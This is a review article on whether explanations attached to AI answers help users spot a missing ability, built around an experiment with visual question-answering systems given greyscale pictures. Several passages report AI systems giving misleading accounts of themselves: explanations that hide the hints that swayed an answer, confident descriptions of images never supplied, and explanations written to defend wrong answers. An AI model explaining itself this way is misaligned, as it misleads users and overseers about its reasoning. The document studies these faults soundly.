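# Showing AI answers with or without explanations: effects on users' judgments of competence

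## What is shown to users and what they are asked to judge

Many AI systems that answer questions can also explain their answers. A program that identifies the season in a photograph can return only the word "summer", or it can add a sentence about green grass and the shadows of trees. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to users, have generally expected explanations to give users a better idea of what a system can do and where it fails. Experimenters test this by comparing people who see only the answers with people who see the same answers with explanations.

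In the answer-only presentation, users see the question and the system's answer. In the answer-plus-explanation presentation, they also see text or an image meant to justify the answer. The answers have to be identical, since otherwise the people who read explanations might be looking at better answers. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) is a study of visual question answering, where a system answers a question about a picture. Both groups of participants saw the same pictures, questions and answers, and one group also saw a generated explanation beneath each answer.

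### Forms of explanation

"Explanation" covers several quite different objects, and they differ most in how they relate to the computation behind the answer.

NLX-GPT, one of the systems in the study by Sieker and colleagues, generates the answer and the explanation together in one pass, as a single string of the form "the answer is … because …". This format does not guarantee that the explanation states what caused the model to give that answer. In PJ-X, another system in the study, an answering model first chooses the answer, and a later stage generates an explanation from the picture, the question and that answer. An explanation generated after the answer is fixed is called post-hoc.

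One model can write a post-hoc explanation for another model's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers to science and mathematics problems from the language model DeepSeek R1 and had another model, DeepSeek V3, write the explanations. They prompted V3 to explain in at most 250 words why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so the explanations are closer to defenses of the answers than to records of how R1 reached them.

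R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes a long text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In the trace that Palod and colleagues reproduce for a calculus problem, R1 tries a substitution, breaks off to express doubts, derives the same property again, and finally considers how to format the letter A. Users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models generally see a tidier text, apparently a summary of the trace, and the experimenters imitated this by having GPT-4o-mini condense R1's traces. A trace could have contributed to the answer because it comes first, but a model writes the summary afterwards, so the summary is closer to a post-hoc explanation than its label suggests.

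An attention map is a heat-map laid over the input image, brightest where the model supposedly relied most on the image. The equivalent for text shades individual words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the decision. Researchers can test such a claim by erasing the supposedly important parts and checking whether the decision changes. Even a map that passes this test doesn't show which features of the highlighted part the model used. If a bright patch covers a red ball, for example, the model may have used the ball's colour, shape or position.

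### Five judgments that studies run together

The question participants are asked after seeing the answers determines what a study can find. Researchers use "trust" and "perceived competence" loosely for at least five different measures. The reliance measure below is behavioural. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates this kind of measure from questionnaire ratings.

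| Judgment | What it concerns | Example of a measure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether this answer is correct | "Do you think the AI's answer is correct?" | Palod and colleagues |
| Reliance | Whether the user adopts the answer | The user's final answer, compared with an earlier one | Raees and Papangelis |
| Trust | The user's attitude to the system | "I trust the AI system's outputs" | Palod and colleagues |
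| Overall competence | How able the system is in general | Agreement that the system "overall is competent" | Sieker and colleagues |
| Competence at a named ability | How able the system is at one thing | Agreement that it "correctly recognizes colors" | Sieker and colleagues |

When users decide whether to accept an answer, they are judging only that answer, and how they judge it depends heavily on whether they can check it. Participants in Sieker and colleagues' study could see the picture, so they could usually tell whether the answer was right. Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking harder so that the explanation would influence participants' judgments. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, which the graduates would seldom be able to solve, although they could follow an explanation.

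Reliance is behaviour. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants first answered by themselves, then saw the system's advice, and then gave a final answer. Some researchers count how often the final answer matches the advice. That figure, the agreement fraction, is a poor measure of reliance on advice, because someone who had already reached the same answer also matches it. Others count how often people switch, which treats a change from wrong to right exactly like a change from right to wrong. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter pair of measures in 2023, which look only at cases where person and system disagree at first. Relative AI reliance captures moves from a wrong initial answer to the system's correct one; relative self-reliance captures cases where the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice. (A questionnaire item such as "I would rely on the AI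 system's recommendations", which Palod and colleagues also asked, records an intention, and sits closer to trust.)

Trust and reliance can differ in everyday life. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It notes that people may take advice from a system they have reservations about. Raees and Papangelis add the opposite case, in which someone trusts a system highly because it tends to agree with them but has never assessed its advice.

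Competence judgments are about the system, not only the item shown. A low overall rating shows that a user thinks poorly of the system, but not what they think is wrong with it. Only ratings of named abilities can show whether a user has identified a capability defect, meaning a specific ability the system lacks while its other abilities remain.

In Sieker and colleagues' study, participants' judgments of individual answers diverged from their judgments of overall competence. When systems that received pictures without colour information answered wrongly, participants rejected about nine in ten answers, whether or not they saw explanations. Yet those who saw explanations rated the systems' overall competence higher, though still low. These judgments can be consistent, because a user may read a wrong answer with an explanation that correctly names a cube and two spheres, and conclude that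 the system at least recognises shapes. Giving the system a higher rating for recognising colours would be a mistake. Whether a higher rating is an error therefore depends on the ability being rated, and a study that collects only one general score cannot determine this.

### Mental models, faithfulness and plausibility

All these ratings reflect the user's mental model, the psychological term for a working picture of what the system can and cannot do. Sieker and colleagues, who take the term from Donald Norman's 1983 work, consider a mental model functional when it corresponds closely to the system's actual capabilities. A user can estimate the system's overall accuracy correctly and still lack a functional model. Suppose a system answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and fails almost only on questions about colour. A user who puts its accuracy at 70 per cent but expects errors on any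 kind of question will often double-check answers that don't need it and miss the pattern in the errors.

Ratings are only indirect evidence of a user's mental model of the AI. In a more demanding method, which Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the AI's decision. To do this well, they need some understanding of how the AI behaves, and general confidence in it is not enough.

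An explanation's effect on the user's mental model depends on its plausibility and its faithfulness, two properties that writers on the subject long conflated. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. For example, training a model to imitate human explanations rewards text that sounds like a person's reasons, but does not guarantee that the text reflects the model's computation. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing, as "Because most training questions with this wording had the answer yes" might be.

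Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes describes how the model arrived at the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the system decides, so better decisions don't establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that explains its answers by shading parts of a text. It shades random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon notice that sensible-looking shading accompanies correct answers, and they would make better decisions, even though the shading has nothing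 to do with how the system decides. The case only has to be conceivable, so it need not specify how the system would know when it is wrong. Better user performance shows that plausible explanations accompany correct answers in that setting. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

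Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, by erasing inputs or comparing similar cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cautions that these tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation only approximates the process it describes and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

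### Why a higher average is not better discrimination

Suppose an explanation raises every rating by half a point on a five-point scale, for working and defective systems alike and for every ability. Users now think better of the systems but are no better or worse at telling which one is defective. Discrimination is how well judgments separate correct from incorrect answers, or an intact system from a defective one. It depends on the differences between ratings, which an average across all of them hides.

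Let H be the share of correct answers that users accept, and F the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Palod and colleagues report both, as "correct judgment" and "misjudgment". *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reliance, with H as the rate of following correct advice and F as the rate of following incorrect advice. The simplest measure of discrimination is H − F. It equals 1 for a user who accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, and 0 for a user whose acceptance is unrelated to correctness, whether that user accepts everything, nothing or every second answer.

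A second measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.70) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.30) ≈ −0.52. Under the theory, each answer gives the user an impression of how right it is, and the user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Correct answers seem somewhat more right on average, but the impressions of correct and incorrect answers overlap. The distance between the two averages is d'. A user who lowers the threshold accepts more answers of both kinds, but d' does not change. A separate measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], describes the user's general readiness to accept answers. It is negative for people inclined to accept and positive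 for people inclined to reject.

In a hypothetical example, users who see only answers accept 50 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 incorrect ones. Persuasive explanations raise these counts to 70 and 50. Informative explanations raise only the number of correct answers accepted, to 70.

| Presentation | H | F | H − F | d' | Wrong among accepted, if the system errs half the time | Wrong among accepted, if it errs one time in ten |
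|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 41.7% | 7.4% |
| Informative explanation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 30.0% | 4.5% |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance over the 200 answers from 40 to 60 per cent but improves neither measure of discrimination, H − F or d'. It only moves the response criterion, c, from 0.26 to −0.26, so users who leaned towards rejecting answers now lean towards accepting them. The informative explanation raises acceptance less, to 50 per cent, and doubles both H − F and d'.

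The two measures do not always agree this closely. If the rates rose to 0.90 and 0.70, H − F would still be 0.20, but d' would be 0.76, because z stretches the scale towards its ends. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers move extreme rates slightly inwards before converting them. One common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes it for a different task, telling AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a participant who accepts four correct answers out of four scores 4.5/5, or 0.90. Estimates for individuals deserve little weight because, with so few answers per person, a single response can change d' substantially.

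The last two columns of the table bring in something that neither H nor F contains, namely how often the system errs. If e is its error rate, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{eF}{eF + (1-e)H}$$

Palod and colleagues call this share "false trust". In the example, replacing a system that errs half the time with one that errs one time in ten cuts the share under the persuasive explanation from 41.7 to 7.4 per cent, though users judge no better. To avoid this problem, Palod and colleagues fixed the error rate at one half, giving each participant four right and four wrong answers. They point out that with a nearly perfect system, even users who trust every answer are right most of the time. False trust also excludes correct answers that users reject, so a user who accepts only one answer, which happens to be correct, has a false trust of zero even after rejecting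 every other correct answer.

The error rate also distorts the most common measure, the accuracy of people's final decisions, which is reported in 16 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. With a system that is right nine times in ten, the persuasive explanation in the example raises the share of correct verdicts from 52 to 68 per cent, close to the informative one's 70, because agreeing with the system is usually right. Berger and colleagues derive the same effect for advice, showing that when the system is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice can improve decisions even if the person can barely tell good advice from bad.

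## Why an explanation might reveal a missing ability, and where the argument can fail

Several different faults can lead to the same wrong answer, so a user who sees only the answer can tell that something failed but not necessarily what. An explanation adds detail that may show which part of the task went wrong. The exposure hypothesis is the claim that explanations let users see which specific ability is defective. Sieker and colleagues started from this hypothesis and expected explanations to make their systems' blindness to colour easier to spot.

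An invented case helps in testing the argument. A chart-reading system recognises bars, labels and colours but cannot count. The manager of a bakery gives it a bar chart of last week's bread sales and asks on how many days the shop sold bread. The shop did not open on Monday, so the chart has six bars. The system answers "seven" and adds one of these explanations:

- The list: "because there are bars for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday and Sunday, which makes seven."
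- The full-week explanation: "because there is one bar for each day of the week."

The list exposes the defect about as plainly as any sentence could, since every label is right and only the total is wrong. The full-week explanation reads just as well and gives the manager much less to go on. For an explanation to teach her that the system cannot count, five premises have to hold:

1. The system uses the defective ability when it produces the explanation.
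2. The defect leaves a mark in the text.
3. The user can compare the text with the evidence.
4. The user blames the right ability.
5. The user carries the lesson to new cases.

If each of the five premises held in, say, 80 per cent of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all five would hold in only about 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is invented, but it shows that the effect could be modest even if every step in the argument is reasonable.

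### Explaining without using the defective ability

The system can write the full-week explanation without counting anything, because the fact that a week has seven days appears often enough in its training text. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, often answer counting questions this way. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a familiar subject as usual and again with only the number of some part changed, such as a rabbit with four ears. People answered 98.9 per cent of counting questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent on the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and 77 per cent of their errors on the altered pictures were the usual number.

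A missing part, like the bakery's missing bar, causes the most trouble. When the edit removed something, the models gave the usual number in 64 to 67 per cent of cases, against 22 to 36 per cent when it added something. Good performance on ordinary pictures gave no warning of this. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of all the models there, 96.9 per cent, and only 47.5 per cent on the altered pictures. A manager who asked only about full weeks would likewise see right answers with true explanations from a system that never counts. (In an earlier test with different pictures and models, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found an average counting accuracy of 17.05 per cent on items such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The gap between the two studies is no measure of progress.)

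Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time, including details such as licence plates and brain nodules, and the descriptions looked no different from those of real images. On six widely used benchmarks, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the experimenters told it that it had no image and should guess, so a system that presents guesses as observations can look more able than one that presents them as guesses.

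The same researchers then trained a small text-only language model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any images, it outscored both the frontier models and radiologists on questions held back from training. Its explanations were comparable to the reference ones, and some were indistinguishable from them. This is close to the strongest possible counterexample to the exposure hypothesis, because the model cannot see at all and its explanations don't reveal this. The frontier models are a weaker counterexample, since they can use an image when they get one. Their behaviour shows that a model can write a convincing visual explanation without looking at an image, but not how often they do this when an image is available.

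*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured the same behaviour separately in 14 models and found rates between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent. Training can reduce it: the method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) eliminated such answers for blank images, though some remained when the model received a wrong image of the right kind. A chart reader trained this way would refuse to describe a blank page, but it might still explain last month's chart as if it were last week's. The trained model also declined some questions that came with the correct image.

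Models can also name colours from prior knowledge rather than from the picture. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed five models line drawings of objects, ranging from uncoloured to fully coloured in, and asked what colour each object was. When the drawing had no colour, four of the models still named a colour in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, apparently the object's usual one. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, and the 173 human participants never did. None of the models named a colour for uncoloured plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Sieker and colleagues suspect that their systems were guessing in the same way when they described green trees in pictures they had received in greyscale.

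The training of those older systems also tended to hide their defects. Their developers trained them on explanations such as "because the grass is green", written by people who could see the grass, so the training data included no explanations written without colour vision.

### Explanations that leave out what drove the answer

Suppose the chart reader answered "seven" because weekly charts usually have seven bars. If it wrote exactly that, the manager would learn that it hadn't counted. Whether models write such sentences is a question about faithfulness, and researchers have mostly studied it by changing something in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the test compactly. Let Y be the model's answer to a prompt, and let Y′ and Z′ be its answer and explanation after the experimenter adds a single factor Δ. The explanation is faithful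 when

$$[\,Y' \neq Y\,] = [\,\Delta \text{ is mentioned in } Z'\,]$$

where each bracket is either true or false. A model can therefore fail by omitting a factor that changed its answer or by crediting one that didn't.

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this type in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they put worked multiple-choice examples before each question, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer in the prompt. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote step-by-step reasons for the wrong answers they had switched to. The experimenters read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

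Reasoning models did better, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

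*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) is closer to the bakery example because it concerns evidence that the system lacks. The experiment gave ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the input for a question. The models answered, predicted what they would answer with the rest, and then received it. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In the median setting, the missing input changed 70.1 per cent of the answers. On each of the four tasks, the models' median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6 per cent. The models underestimated the change in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition. In the other two, no answers changed.

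Part of that gap came from the prompt's wording, which described repeating the current answer as normal whenever the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues retested two models without this remark, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent. Across four alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 settings. If a chart reader had the same tendency and the picture failed to load, it would answer "seven" from the chart's title and add that the title was enough to answer the question.

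These experiments bear only indirectly on the exposure hypothesis, because they test whether a model mentions something that influenced it, and a missing ability isn't an influence of that kind. An unfaithful explanation can also expose the defect. Even if the system had chosen "seven" before writing the list, the six names would still contradict that number.

Nemitz and colleagues found a contradiction like this in the reasoning of GPT-5-mini. The model set 50 per cent as the share of an object that must be red for the object to count as red, described the apple in the drawing as predominantly white, and still answered "red". With objects that have a strong usual colour, it broke its stated rules in nearly 60 per cent of cases. People also stated a threshold about twice the one they applied, which Nemitz and colleagues attribute to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is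 coloured. But a reader of the model's reasoning about the apple can see a correct observation next to a conclusion that conflicts with it, as the exposure hypothesis requires.

### Checking the text and blaming the right ability

The manager can check "one bar for each day" against the chart in a few seconds. If the explanation were "I counted the bars one by one", she could check the total but not whether the system had counted that way. Javadov and colleagues had to rerun every model with different inputs to find out whether its statements about itself were true, and few users will do that. Some users can't check the statements about the task either. Palod and colleagues used exam problems that were too hard for their participants, and found that explanations written to defend an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

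If the manager does look and finds a bar missing, she still has to work out why the system got it wrong. It may be unable to count, it may overlook gaps in a row of bars, or it may have barely used the picture and relied on what weeks are normally like. Depending on the cause, she would do all the counting herself, look out for gaps, or tell the system to read the chart bar by bar.

Alzahrani and colleagues faced this ambiguity with real models. They mostly used small numbers, which models count best, and examined the wrong answers. Poor counting should produce a range of wrong numbers, but most of the wrong answers were the usual number for the subject. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures were digitally altered also raised accuracy.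 The models' internal activations contained some of the visual evidence for the right number, but the models made too little use of it. The researchers needed hundreds of paired pictures and access to the models' internals to distinguish poor counting from a tendency to ignore the picture, whereas the manager has only one chart and one sentence.

How far one sentence can help her depends on how much likelier it is under one fault than under another. In terms of odds,

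$$\frac{P(\text{cannot count} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{overlooks gaps} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{cannot count})}{P(\text{overlooks gaps})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{cannot count})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{overlooks gaps})}$$

Suppose a system that cannot count would write the list in 40 of 100 such cases, and a system that overlooks gaps would write it in 5 of 100. After reading the list, the manager should multiply her odds that the system cannot count, rather than that it overlooks gaps, by eight. If both systems write the full-week explanation equally often, reading it should not change her odds, however well written it is.

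### Predicting the next answer

A manager who understands the defect will distrust the system when she asks how many products sold out, but rely on it when she asks which day was busiest. Researchers can test this kind of transfer with forward simulation, in which people predict a system's answers to new questions. The researchers compare predictions made with and without an explanation of an earlier answer.

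Language models do benefit from explanations in this test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Five models, several of them also among the 18, then predicted what each of the 18 would answer about a slightly different patient. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver, where A is the predictors' accuracy:

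$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 76 per cent with them, the gain is 20 per cent of the possible improvement (0.06/0.30). The actual gains ran from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that an explanation carries some information about the particular model that wrote it.

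Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without an explanation of its original answer and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of that size could be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, since the explanations always came second. Language models on the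 same kind of task, covering GPT-4 and two other models, improved by 15 to 32 points on average, depending on the judge and the type of explanation. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to human readers.

The participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Judging by their written comments, they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Other explanations contained a striking detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, which led some participants to abandon a correct prediction.

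### Why users may think better of the system anyway

Psychologists have several accounts of why a reader might gain confidence without gaining much insight, all of them older than language models.

One way the argument can fail is through the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one quality raises ratings of unrelated ones. Nisbett and Wilson tested it in 1977 by showing students an interview with a college instructor who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. By analogy, a well-phrased explanation would raise the manager's rating of all the chart reader's abilities, including counting. Inferring one ability from another isn't always a mistake, because abilities often go together. A system that reads labels correctly probably counts better,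 on average, than one that can't read them. The inference fails here because the chart reader reads labels correctly but counts poorly, a combination users have no particular reason to expect.

Fluency can work as a cue to ability in a similar way. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues had a lecturer deliver the same script either smoothly or haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version rated the lecturer as better prepared and more knowledgeable and expected to remember more, but they remembered no more than the others. A person's fluency is at least some evidence of preparation, but a language model writes fluently about nearly everything, including charts it has not looked at, so its fluency is a much weaker cue.

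The mere presence of a reason may also persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94 per cent agreed when told the experimenter was in a rush. People who cite the study as proof that any reason will do leave out the result for twenty pages, where 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason and 42 per cent agreed when given the real one.

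The replication record is thin for such a famous result. A 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, reported 1,514 citations, including unsceptical ones in applied journals, but only a partial replication, by Valerie Folkes in 1985. In her *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, which reports four studies, people were less willing to comply when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have been paying attention to the content of the reason. Langer and her co-authors disputed Folkes's interpretation, but both sets of results suggest that content matters at least some of the time.

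Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Users of a prototype that recommended meals saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and those who saw empty explanations trusted the system about as much as those who saw real ones. The study had 30 participants in three groups, far too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation were equally effective. It also measured trust, so it can't show whether people who read empty reasons would misjudge a particular ability.

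The illusion of explanatory depth concerns the reader's view of their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how the devices work. The drop was much smaller for facts, procedures and the plots of films, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. A manager who has read a few explanations may likewise feel that she knows how the chart reader works until somebody asks her to predict its next answer. Chromik and colleagues found something similar in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Non-technical users of an explanation tool rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined that understanding. But feeling that you understand a system is different from thinking it is competent,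 so we can't predict from the illusion alone how the manager will rate the chart reader's counting.

### What four hypotheses predict

The exposure hypothesis has three main rivals. On the halo hypothesis, explanations improve the user's impression of the system as a whole. On the persuasion hypothesis, each explanation works as an argument for its answer, and users rate the system higher only because they think it is right more often. The third is that explanations have no effect.

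Two of these effects can occur together and partly cancel out. If explanations lower the rating for counting by half a point because they expose the defect, and a halo raises every rating by half a point, the rating for counting stays the same and the ratings for labels and colours go up. An experimenter who asked only about counting would report no effect. The gap between the ratings of the intact abilities and the rating of the defective one is more informative, because exposing the defect widens it and a uniform halo does not change it.

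Measuring acceptance best distinguishes persuasion from the halo effect when users cannot check the answers. If they can check them, acceptance may hardly change under any of the hypotheses. The table shows the change each hypothesis predicts when users see a defective system's explanations as well as its answers.

| Hypothesis | Rating of the defective ability | Ratings of the intact abilities | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers |
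|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Falls | Unchanged, or rises if the text displays them | Unchanged or rises | Falls, unless users already reject them |
| Halo | Rises | Rise by a similar amount | Little change, perhaps a small rise | Little change, perhaps a small rise |
| Persuasion | Rises if users take wrong answers for right ones | Rise for the same reason | Rises | Rises |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

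## An experiment with systems that could not see colour

Testing the exposure hypothesis requires knowing which ability a system lacks, and even the developers of most modern systems are not sure. Sieker and colleagues, who presented their study at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2024, avoided this problem by creating the defect themselves. They gave greyscale pictures to systems that had learned from colour ones. Then they showed people the colour originals with the systems' answers and asked how well the systems recognised colours, shapes and materials.

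### Photographs and rendered scenes

People find visual question answering easy, and it draws on abilities that are fairly simple to tell apart. Sieker and colleagues distinguished four: recognising colours, recognising shapes, recognising materials, and understanding the scene, including objects' positions and relative sizes.

Half of the questions came from VQA-X, a dataset of about 33,000 questions on everyday photographs, with answers and with reasons written by people. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) say they wanted to avoid questions like "What is the color of the banana?", because people struggle to explain why a banana looks yellow. They looked for questions that a person must be at least nine years old to answer. Colour in VQA-X is therefore mostly a clue to something else, as when green grass suggests the season.

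The other half came from CLEVR-X (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built from computer-rendered scenes. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a box, sphere or cylinder, made of rubber or metal, in one of eight colours and two sizes, which allows 96 combinations. One question is how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball. The answer is 1, and the explanation is that there is a cyan cylinder to the ball's right.

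A program generated all 3.6 million explanations in CLEVR-X. Each question comes with a list of operations that answer it, such as finding the red objects and counting them. Salewski and colleagues ran these operations on a complete description of the scene, recorded the objects they found, and inserted them into sentence templates. The explanations are therefore correct, and a reader can answer the question without seeing the picture. The explanations in VQA-X, which people wrote, are much less uniform. Some only describe the photograph, and others rely on outside knowledge, such as what cars looked like in the 1950s.

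CLEVR-X seems better suited to detecting a system that cannot see colour. A system trained on its explanations will keep naming colours, and without colour information it should name wrong ones fairly often. But the program that generates the explanations also repeats any properties mentioned in the question, to make clear that both refer to the same object. A system can learn to do the same and take a colour word from the question without using the picture.

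### Three systems trained to explain themselves

Sieker and colleagues used NLX-GPT on both datasets, Uni-NLX only on CLEVR-X, and PJ-X only on VQA-X. They left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT because they wanted systems built specifically to give explanations with their answers.

NLX-GPT combines CLIP, a model that turns pictures into numerical features, with a reduced version of the language model GPT-2. It has roughly 180 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argue in *NLX-GPT* that writing the answer and explanation as one text connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. The connection is looser than this suggests, because the answer comes first and is already fixed when the model writes the explanation. Sammani and colleagues also point out that if someone inserts another system's answer after the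 question, NLX-GPT will explain that answer instead.

Uni-NLX has the same architecture and also writes answer and explanation together, but Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) trained it on seven sets of explanations at once, about a million examples in all. They describe the result more cautiously, writing in a footnote that these "explanations" are not accounts of the model's decision process and that training has taught the model to add supplementary information about the answer. This description applies equally to NLX-GPT.

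PJ-X, the post-hoc system, picks one of the 3,000 most common answers and then justifies it with a heat-map and a sentence. The experiment tested the sentences.

An earlier test gave some reason to expect these explanations to help. Park and colleagues had asked people to guess whether a system that was right half the time had answered a VQA-X question correctly. People guessed correctly in 57.5 per cent of cases without an explanation and in 70.0 per cent with PJ-X's sentence and heat-map. However, they saw the correct answer and not the system's own. If the correct answer was "no" and the sentence supported "yes", the system had evidently got it wrong. An explanation could therefore reveal the system's answer without helping anyone work out which ability had failed.

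### Taking away colour

Sieker and colleagues trained each system further on full-colour pictures from the dataset it would be tested on. They used greyscale versions of some pictures only during testing, so the systems had learned to use colour but had not been trained to answer without it.

The experimenters kept a question only if the system answered it correctly from the colour picture and incorrectly from the greyscale one. This removed questions that were too hard for the system even with colour and questions it could answer without colour, so the experimenters could attribute the remaining errors to the missing colour. It also meant that every answer in the colour condition was right and every answer in the greyscale condition was wrong, so any comparison between the two conditions also compares right answers with wrong ones.

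The final set had 128 items, 32 for each of the four pairings of system and dataset, half of them in colour and half in greyscale. Sieker and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers with normal colour vision through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Eighty took part in Experiment A, where they saw answers without explanations, and the other eighty took part in Experiment X, where they saw both. Each participant rated 32 items, so twenty people rated each item in each experiment.

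Participants always saw the pictures in colour, and nobody told them that the systems had received some of them in grey. Each person's 32 items mixed the systems, the datasets and the two conditions. Sieker and colleagues mixed them to stop people from getting used to one style of answering, but this also kept anyone from studying one defective system over several answers in a row.

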